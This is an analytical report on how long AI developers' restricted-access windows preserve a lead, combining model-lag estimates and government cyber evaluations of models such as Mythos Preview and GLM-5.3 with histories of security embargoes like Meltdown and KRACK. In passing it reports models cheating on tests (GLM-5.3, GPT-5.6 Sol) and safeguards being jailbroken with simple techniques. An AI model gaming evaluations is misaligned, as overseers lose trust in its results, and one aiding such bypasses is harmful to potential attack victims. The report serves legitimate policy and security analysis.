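In December, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones. Raschka measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

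The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October roughly matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April, and warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

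Much of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from when the count stops. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, some weeks before Epoch measured the lag. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so by Raschka's method the lag was roughly 100 to 130 days when GLM-5.3 was released. That is still longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days, so open-weight developers may be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

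Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimated in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used METR's data on the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Because Mozilla fitted a trend to many models, its estimate does not jump whenever a new one comes out. Epoch AI's list *Open-weight models* gives a similar average lag for general ability of four months in 2026, up from about three in October 2025.

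In its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A model's lag can therefore depend on how long it has to work without help.

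| Estimate | Open-weight model | Subject | When the count stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | Publication of the weights | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Release in June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Several | Software tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
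| Epoch AI | Several | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |

### How close are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google?

The lead among the three big American developers changed hands several times in 2026. On 30 April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 on a general index, ahead of the best models from Google and Anthropic at 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July Anthropic's Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by one point, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. By late October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch's general index with 169. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

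Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, the same as Fable 5.1, and reached the public on 13 October, 42 days after Fable 5.1. Converting points to time gives a similar gap. Epoch treats eight points as about four months, so Argon, three points behind the leaders, trailed them by about six weeks.

Google had not been that close to the frontier since February. In early September its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157. A developer can go from months behind to weeks behind with one release, so a company planning a testing window cannot safely assume that a rival will still be behind when the window closes.

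### Sixteen days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI gave both models the same hacking tests, so they make an unusually good pair for measuring how long a lead lasts.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI first tested whether models could break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then used a harder test, The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack it later also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) each.

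Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. Both simulations are easier than most real targets because they have no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say how it would do against strong defences.

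AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The two models were close on shorter tasks too. AISI tested them on six tasks that it expected to take human experts more than eight hours, and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

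On those scores, Anthropic's lead lasted 16 days. But AISI had meanwhile received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The six successes, against three for GPT-5.5, are weak evidence of a renewed lead, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. When AISI later tested GPT-5.6, it recorded two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 instead of three, which also shows how much such small samples can vary. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, since no other model had finished that simulation.

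Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for 63 days. For the last 47 of them, anyone could use an OpenAI model that had matched Mythos Preview's first published result on the network attack, although an attacker would still have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

### When did an open-weight model reach that level?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July with its weights due by 27 July, was the first serious candidate for parity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, once in ten attempts. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the British and American institutes judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. AISI had said almost the same of Mythos Preview in April.

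Kimi K3 was much less reliable, though. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. The leading American models had by then reached 28.5. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed it significantly below the frontier at writing exploits. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it had no verified solutions in the hardest set of problems.

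GLM-5.3, which followed in August, has a better claim to parity. In September, Anthropic staff argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making an unrestricted rival look dangerous. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also found that GLM-5.3 could do real damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for each of the six recent versions of Firefox it was told to attack, at a cost of about $1,000 per exploit.

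Those Firefox attacks started from fixes that Mozilla had already published but not yet sent to users. A fix shows where the flaw is, so working from one is easier than finding an unknown flaw, as Mythos Preview had done repeatedly. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 also carried out some successful multistage attacks, but it got some of its right answers by cheating, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, a little below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165.

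The evidence suggests that an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview's April level in August, 116 to 146 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but probably fell slightly short of it. This was sooner than Anthropic had expected. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills.

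### How many exclusive days can a window provide?

A simple calculation shows why a longer window does not bring a proportionally longer lead. Suppose a developer has three rivals, each of which releases a comparable model every 90 days on average, at random times and independently of the others. Together they release one every 30 days on average, and the chance that none arrives in the first *t* days is e^(−*t*/30).

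The developer is alone on a given day only if no rival has arrived by then. Adding up the chance of this for each day in a window of *W* days gives the expected number of exclusive days, 30(1 − e^(−*W*/30)). The table compares this number with real release dates from 2026.

| Window | Chance that no rival arrives | Expected exclusive days | Average from 2026 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 63% | 11 | 12 |
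| 30 days | 37% | 19 | 23 |
| 63 days | 12% | 26 | 31.5 |
| 90 days | 5% | 28.5 | 31.5 |

Extending the window from 30 days to 90 adds 60 days of waiting but fewer than ten expected exclusive days. The expected number of exclusive days never exceeds 30, however long the window, because the expected wait for the first rival is 30 days.

The real dates are 7 April (Mythos Preview), 23 April (GPT-5.5), 9 June (Fable 5), 9 July (GPT-5.6), 1 September (Fable 5.1), 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) and 13 October (Gemini 4 Argon). All are public releases except Mythos Preview, and each came from a different developer than the one before. The gaps were 16, 47, 30, 54, 2 and 40 days, an average of 31.5, which is close to the model's 30.

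This agreement depends partly on which models count as comparable. The list leaves out several releases, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding Kimi K3, which scored three points below Fable 5 on the general index in July, would cut the average gap to 27 days. Under a stricter standard, if only half of rivals' releases matched the developer in the area under test, the average wait would be 60 days, and a 30-day window would provide about 24 exclusive days instead of 19.

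Companies plan their releases, so the arrivals may be less random than the model assumes. If three rivals each released a model exactly every 90 days, on unrelated schedules, the expected exclusive days would be 11, 18 and 22.5 for windows of 14, 30 and 90 days. The results for short windows barely change. It would be a more serious problem if companies hurried to answer each other's launches, because rivals would then tend to release just when a developer was trying to wait. The two days between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are weak evidence of this, because random timing would produce a gap that short in about a third of sequences of six releases.

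### What parity does to each purpose

Parity does the least harm to testing of the model and its safeguards, because models with similar abilities can behave very differently. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. Yet GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks that SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Testing GLM-5.3 would not have shown how well Claude's safeguards worked, or the reverse.

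Tests of a rival would also not have revealed misbehaviour, such as how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. Even a new version of the same model may need new tests. AISI found that the later Mythos Preview finished a simulation that the earlier version had failed.

Parity changes what a developer can achieve by acting on test results. Repairing a weak safeguard still stops people from misusing that model, but holding a model back because of a dangerous ability protects few people if anyone can already get that ability from a rival model that lacks safeguards.

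Defenders lose more, though less than the number of exclusive days suggests. Their head start shrinks substantially only when attackers can use an equally good model without effective safeguards. A rival's well-protected model may even help defenders as a group by giving a similar tool to organisations the first developer left out. GPT-5.5 gave such a tool to companies outside Project Glasswing. If its safeguards held, Glasswing's partners had a head start of four to five months, until GLM-5.3 arrived, rather than 16 days.

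At their recent rate of about three fixes a day, open-source maintainers would have time to repair only a small part of the backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported. They would fix about 60 in the 19 exclusive days of a typical 30-day window, and about 420 in the 130 or so days before GLM-5.3. A company that repairs its own code, like Mozilla, gains far more from a few weeks.

Once attackers have a capable open-weight model, late fixes also become riskier. The Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 could turn a published fix into an attack before users had received the update. Partners who delivered their fixes before August avoided this danger. Slower partners now have to get each fix to users almost as soon as they publish it.

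Keeping a capability from attackers is the one purpose of a window that parity can defeat completely. It fails as soon as one comparable model is available without working safeguards, however careful the other developers have been. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that this had already happened. That was probably too early. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's network attack, and CAISI rated it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The argument was much stronger by the end of August.

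A closed rival model reduces the value of a window less than an open-weight one does, because its developer can block requests and close accounts. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, which suggests that a determined attacker could often get past such safeguards. Open-weight models have usually taken more than 30 days to catch up, so the main threat to a 30-day window is a poorly protected closed model. Open-weight models are the greater threat to arrangements that last many months, such as the continuing restrictions on Mythos.

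The protection also has to start again with each new model. When GLM-5.3 was at 160 on the cybersecurity index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 171. Holding back a model at 171 could still keep attackers from gaining whatever abilities the extra 11 points represent, even though they could already get the abilities of April's models.

### Do unreleased models give a developer a longer lead?

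All these lags start from a public release or announcement, but developers have their models earlier. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 58 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners 13 days before the public got it. A developer might therefore be months ahead even when its public scores match those of other developers.

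But its rivals have unreleased models too. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before launch, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), so OpenAI also had a working model well before 23 April. Nobody can tell whether the private gap was longer or shorter than 16 days without knowing when each company first had a model at that level.

For two of the three purposes, the public dates are more useful. Attackers cannot use a rival's unreleased model unless it leaks, so the defenders' head start and the effort to withhold the capability both last until the rival releases it. A real private lead would also help, because a developer that knows it is far ahead can set a longer window. But the developer may overestimate its lead, and a rival with an equal model ready to launch can end that lead in a day, possibly without warning.

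### Do equal scores mean equal models?

Benchmarks can also make rivals look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's scores more than its ability to solve new problems. If the same held for the index Raschka used, the true lag could be about twice as long.

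Kimi K3 came within three points of Fable 5 on the general index in July, but it completed far fewer steps of AISI's network attack than the leading American models. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported signs of brittleness behind its high scores. Mozilla found that the gap varied by kind of task. Kimi K3 nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol at working in a computer terminal, but was 92 rating points behind Fable 5 on professional work. Under the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

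This objection is a good reason to doubt claims that open-weight models have already caught up. It is a weaker reason to doubt parity between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models traded places on several different tests and did about equally well on AISI's long simulated attack in April.

Attackers also need only a model that is good enough for the target. If Kimi K3 really succeeds at The Last Ones one time in ten, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so repeating an attack may be cheap. AISI's simulation does not penalise failed attempts, but real defenders might notice them, which would give a more reliable model a larger advantage. Against a small company that does not monitor its network, a model four months behind may do as much harm as the leading one.

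## Who is left out of early access, and what does exclusion cause?

Most organisations do not get early access. Those not told about a security flaw have no fix ready when it becomes public. They also never agreed to keep it secret, and if they suspect that others know something, they have good reason to search for the flaw and publish what they find. Excluded software makers and researchers have done both. A rival AI developer is just as free to act early, but competition gives it a stronger reason to hurry than exclusion does.

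### Meltdown and Spectre

Processors save time by predicting what a program will need next and doing that work in advance. This leaves traces in the processor's fast memory even when the prediction is wrong. Two flaws called Meltdown and Spectre let an attacker's program use these traces to work out other programs' passwords or encryption keys. Cloud companies were most at risk because their customers share computers, so one customer could spy on another.

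Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, according to the Daily Herald's *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*. Project Zero extended its usual 90-day deadline to 9 January 2018 because the fixes required work across the industry. Intel (2018) told a House committee that a core group of companies developed the fixes first. Intel then informed some computer makers and cloud providers, which had to keep the information confidential.

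Organisations learned of the flaws at very different times. Most of the Linux dates in the table come from *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019), a talk by a kernel maintainer who worked on the fixes.

| Organisation | When it learned of the flaws | Notice before 3 January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 216 days |
| Google's own incident responders | Mid-July | Over 5 months |
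| Microsoft and Apple | By August | About 5 months |
| Red Hat and SUSE | September | About 4 months |
| Linux maintainers for Intel and AMD processors | October (part of Meltdown); 21 December (Spectre) | 13 days for Spectre |
| FreeBSD | Late December | Two weeks at most |
| Debian, OpenBSD, the cloud provider Joyent, CERT/CC | On publication | None |

Google's place in the table was an accident. TechTarget (2018) reported that the chip makers assumed Google already knew about the flaws because its Project Zero team had found them. But Project Zero had told nobody else at Google, and had said so in its email to the chip makers.

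The secret came out early because Linux developers fix the kernel in public. By mid-2017 researchers at Graz University of Technology had published KAISER, a patch for a lesser weakness. That autumn they noticed engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft pushing hard to get it into Linux without always explaining why. According to Daniel Gruss of the Graz team, Amazon found that one patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, yet still wanted every Linux user to have it. The researchers suspected that the companies were hurrying to fix something much worse. On 3 December their own tests proved Meltdown attacks worked.

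Engineers at Cyberus, a German company, found the flaw at about the same time, after one of them tested an idea that the researcher Anders Fogh had published in July. Simultaneous discoveries like this are common in the field, according to cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), because researchers all start from the same published work and see much the same next steps. Both teams told Intel. Intel took more than a week to reply that others had already reported the flaws, and it let the teams join the group only after they pressed. They then worked through Christmas and kept the secret, so including them did no visible harm to the embargo.

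Other people who read the patches had made no such promise. On 1 January a blogger worked out that apparently all modern processor designs had an embargoed flaw (python sweetness, *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches*, 2018). A news report followed the next day. On 3 January Google (2018) published its account six days ahead of schedule, because press reports and speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

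Microsoft, Google and Amazon had protected their cloud customers by then, but Joyent had not. Its chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill, complained that others had "a six-month head start", according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). Developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, were still writing their Meltdown fix on 8 January and expected testing to run into the following week. FreeBSD's security officer blamed the delay on late notice (Tetlow (2018), in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*). Developers of the other BSD systems, including OpenBSD, learned of the flaws only when they were made public, according to Warner, in *Spectre & Meltdown*. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, called this "selective disclosure" in an interview quoted in Breaking News' *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*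 (2018).

Early notice was less useful to the Linux companies than it should have been, because Intel kept them from working together. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel developer, said that SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical could not talk to each other until the last week of December and developed different solutions (eWeek (2018)). Gleixner recalled that there were three sets of patches for Spectre and all were broken. Kroah-Hartman also said that Intel never told Oracle. This is doubtful because the Daily Herald reported that Oracle was submitting related Linux patches in November.

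### What Congress heard

In January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven of the companies. None had told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. The White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency had not known either, Digital Trends reported. Intel replied that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January but the news broke first.

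That explanation is plausible, and it shows the danger of being told last. Those who expect to hear a few days before publication get no warning if the date is brought forward by a week. A Microsoft programme warned some governments five days ahead, which would have been a day too late for this leak, as CERT/CC's Art Manion told the Senate (Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*).

Manion was speaking at the Senate Commerce Committee's July hearing, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018). The committee's chairman, John Thune, said at the hearing that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). Arm's witness said Arm had done so too, after telling the manufacturers that use its designs. If so, Arm must have told some part of the government other than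 US-CERT.

Senators also objected to some of the companies that were told early, including the Chinese firms Lenovo and Alibaba. Thune said the committee had confirmed that Huawei was told early too (CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*). A former NSA employee thought it nearly certain that Beijing had known as a result, because China monitors communications so closely. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information baseless.

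Intel said it had chosen companies that could help protect users. The senators also cared about which government a company might answer to. A large foreign manufacturer can meet Intel's criterion but still worry the senators, and excluding it would leave its customers unprotected. Even Thune conceded that telling Huawei was "perhaps necessary".

### Would a wider circle have worked better?

Intel argued that telling more technology companies would probably not have brought fixes sooner and would have raised the risk of a leak. Intel is right about the risk, since any extra recipient could leak, but its claim about fixes is hard to reconcile with FreeBSD's delay. That claim is more convincing for organisations that only run the equipment, because a hospital or power company cannot write a fix for a processor. But even they may need time to test a patch before installing it, as Thune and the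 House committee's chairman wrote in a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

Several of the first fixes caused harm. Intel's updates made computers unstable, and an update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion attributed these problems partly to the complexity of the flaws and partly to a lack of time. Wider early access would have helped only with the lack of time.

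Manion thought that the process had been "reasonably successful" but that the companies had worried too much about leaks. CERT/CC usually tells more vendors than Intel and its partners did, and Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had notified in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. This is good evidence for wider notice in ordinary cases, though few of those cases can have involved as many companies, or lasted as long, as Meltdown and Spectre. Manion recommended shorter embargoes when more parties take part. He would first tell those who can fix the original fault, then the makers of products that contain it and, in rare cases, large service providers and bodies that protect critical infrastructure.

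The next major Intel flaw, which became public in August 2018, was handled better. Intel told Linux developers earlier and let everyone involved talk to each other, according to *Handling of embargoed security issues* (Gleixner, 2018). The developers also created a formal procedure for such cases. Companies' lawyers wanted confidentiality agreements, but the kernel community is not a legal body and could not sign them. Developers now make a pledge instead. Anyone who breaks it loses access to the current case and future ones, which can work as a punishment because the developers have access to lose.

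### OpenBSD and the KRACK patch

KRACK was a flaw in the encryption that protects Wi-Fi networks. Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered it, told OpenBSD around 15 July 2017 and proposed to publish at the end of August. He then realised that the fault lay in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so far more products needed fixing. He brought in CERT/CC, which notified a wide range of vendors on 28 August, and the publication date moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August.

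OpenBSD patched the KRACK flaw 47 days before the new disclosure date but in line with the original one (Fichtner 2017, *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*). The OpenBSD developer Stefan Sperling said that the project had already complained that six weeks was too long. He expected news of the flaw to spread among insiders, who could then attack users who didn't know about it. He also said that Vanhoef had given "an agreeing nod" to the early patch (isopenbsdsecu.re, *Embargoes handling*).

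Vanhoef agreed that he had allowed the patch as a compromise, but he later regretted it because others could have found the flaw by studying the change. He said OpenBSD would be notified closer to the end of an embargo in future. One member of a BSD users' mailing list objected that OpenBSD would now be notified later because it fixes things quickly (Raúl, in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*).

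Both sides had a reasonable argument, because an early patch helps one group at the expense of another. Suppose a project's users make up a share *s* of everyone at risk. Patching early lowers the risk to each of its users by *r* and raises the risk to each of the other people by *q*. Overall risk falls only if *rs* is greater than *q*(1 − *s*). For a project with 1% of the users, *r* would have to be more than 99 times *q*. But the project's own users gain whenever *r* is above zero, so a small project that seeks only to protect them will always patch early. In the KRACK case, *q* may have been small, since the embargo held until October even though the patch was public.

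Late notice did not make OpenBSD more cooperative. In 2018 de Raadt gave a conference talk about Lazy FPU, another processor flaw, which was under an embargo that did not include OpenBSD. After the talk Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer, wrote a working exploit within a couple of hours, which made the embargo pointless. Percival said someone had leaked the flaw to de Raadt, while OpenBSD's developers said they had found it themselves. Either way, OpenBSD had not agreed to wait. Later that year OpenBSD was also outside the embargo on a serious flaw in Xorg, a graphics program it uses.

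OpenBSD was left out partly by its own choice. In 2014 de Raadt had turned down a place on a private mailing list, saying that nobody paid the project to do such work. Grsecurity, which makes security patches for Linux, refuses on principle to join any embargo, so better rules for choosing recipients would not bring in everyone.

### How linux-distros chooses its members

The private linux-distros list gives a small group early notice, and anyone can read the rules for joining it. Its administrator set out nine conditions in Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*. An applicant must:

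- maintain a Unix-like operating system that makes substantial use of open-source code;
- have users outside its own organisation;
- show at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public;
- do more than repackage another member's system, or explain why early notice would still speed up its fixes;
- take part in the relevant public communities;
- accept the secrecy rules;
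- do some of the list's work, such as testing patches or watching for leaks;
- handle encrypted email;
- find a current member, or an established outsider with no ties to the applicant, to vouch for one of its people.

Most of these conditions concern what an applicant would do with early notice. A distributor that takes months to release a fix gains little from a few days' warning, so it does not qualify, however large it is. Applicants post their requests in public, where others can question them. When someone from a large Chinese cloud company asked to join, the administrator pointed to the published conditions and invited a request in the usual form (Solar Designer (2023), in *How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?*). Openwall lists 20 members, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as well as far smaller organisations such as Debian, Gentoo and Slackware.

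The requirement for someone to vouch favours people with connections, though people can also earn those connections through years of public work. A larger weakness is that the rules limit who may receive reports but cannot make anyone send them. Nobody gave the list advance notice of Copy Fail in 2026, and Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* described frustration among Linux developers. The security company Qualys has since decided to coordinate kernel flaws only with the kernel's own security team. The list's administrator did not blame other researchers for doing much the same, but still thought that carefully timed notice to the distributors could work well in some cases (Openwall). Kroah-Hartman responded to the criticism by saying that the kernel team had worked largely without the list for most of the time since 2005.

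### Who counts as a trusted partner for an AI model?

The US government has published nothing comparable for AI. Executive Order 14409 does not set conditions for trusted partners. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the list of partners is also secret. Companies cannot tell whether they qualify for early access or why they did not get it.

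The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for early-access partners based on an organisation's function. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Their checks would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but publishing the criteria for partners need not delay any particular model.

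Anthropic chose its partners for Mythos Preview roughly by function, but the government chose by location when it let US organisations use Mythos 5 again before partners abroad. A foreign water company could therefore qualify by function and still lose access because of its location. Similarly, the Senate did not accept Huawei's usefulness as reason enough to give it early access.

Foreign governments are in a similar position. In 2026, Britain's AISI had to wait for American models for a time at Washington's request. In August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner under the framework. The European Union declined to comment to Axios.

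An organisation left out of early access to a model is harmed less than one left out of an embargo if its suppliers have access. Mozilla's access to Mythos Preview protected everyone who updated Firefox. But nobody else will search an organisation's private software. JPMorganChase was one of Anthropic's first partners and could use the model to examine its own systems. A bank without access could get safer browsers and operating systems from its suppliers, but it would have to examine its own payment software with weaker tools. Small companies that write their own code have the same problem and fewer staff to deal with it.

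Some AI developers are also left out of discussions about the rules. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework in August, and smaller developers worried that the government was helping the largest ones. Forlini reported that a variety of smaller companies attended. Both accounts may be right, because there was more than one meeting, but neither suggests that officials briefed the whole industry.

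Developers of open-weight models did not know whether they could submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others think exclusion helps companies that are catching up, because they face fewer obstacles. The fear about customers would be more justified if the government published a list of reviewed models, but even without one, developers can advertise a review themselves, and cautious buyers such as banks may well take notice.

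### Does exclusion make a rival developer release early?

OpenBSD had a finished patch, and delaying its release left users exposed. A rival AI developer has no equivalent reason to hurry, because releasing its own model doesn't fix anyone's software, although it does let customers search for flaws themselves.

A rival does have a commercial reason to release a comparable model, because organisations that can't get a restricted model may pay for one that is nearly as good. This market grows as the developer turns more of them away. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but early-access partners had already tried GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's decision was probably not the main reason for the timing. Competition would have pushed OpenAI to release GPT-5.5 even if Anthropic had given OpenAI access to Mythos.

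Giving a rival developer early access to a model would not make it delay its own releases. The Graz researchers held back their findings after joining the Meltdown group because waiting was a condition of joining. Anthropic's partners accepted limits on how they used Mythos Preview, but those limits did not require them to delay their own models. Google, one of the first partners, went on releasing its own.

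Being left out of the rules may matter more than being left out of early access to a model. Because the US framework reportedly covers only closed models, an open-weight developer can publish while a closed rival is still on day 10 of a 30-day review. Few open-weight models have caught up that quickly, so a closed model from a company outside the process is the more likely problem. Officials may not have briefed that company, or it may wrongly believe its model falls below the secret threshold. It might not know that another developer was waiting. SiCk ended the Dirty Frag embargo without knowing it existed, and a developer could cut short a rival's head start the same way.

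## What happens when a government wants to be told first?

Most organisations need an invitation to join an embargo or a testing window, but a government can demand early notice. A state that learns of a flaw early can protect its own systems, or its spies can use the flaw against others until a fix comes out. China has made companies report flaws to the government since 2021, and the European Union began doing so in September 2026. That month, reporters learned that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before Britain's AISI did. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October.

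### Keep a flaw or report it?

The United States uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide what to do with flaws that its own agencies discover. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds or buys a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board from ten departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA and the Commerce Department. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. The board weighs how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw against the flaw's value for spying or police work. If the members cannot agree, they vote. Each year they reconsider every flaw they have kept secret. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws this way, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, but it did not publish how many it kept secret.

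Keeping a flaw secret can go badly wrong. The NSA reportedly used one in Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen its attack code. Microsoft released a patch in March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in English hospitals. The warning protected everyone who installed the patch in time, but Microsoft could have fixed the flaw years earlier if the NSA had reported it.

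### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Few companies can fix a serious flaw that quickly, so the ministry will usually learn of it while users are still exposed. The ministry passes the reports to China's national computer emergency team and to a centre under the police ministry. The rule also bars people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. Microsoft limited what it tells Chinese companies in its early-warning programme because of rules like this.

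The Chinese rule covers far more than the American process. The American board considers only flaws that the government has found or bought, while the Chinese ministry also receives reports of flaws that companies find in their own products. A company that obeys the rule effectively adds the Chinese state to every embargo it joins on flaws in those products.

### Log4Shell

The best-known case under the Chinese rule involved Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep records of their activity. One of its features looked up extra information when a record contained certain text. An attacker could type a line naming their own computer into a chat box, and if the server recorded that line, Log4j would fetch code from that computer and run it. Companies had built Log4j into a huge number of products, often without realising it.

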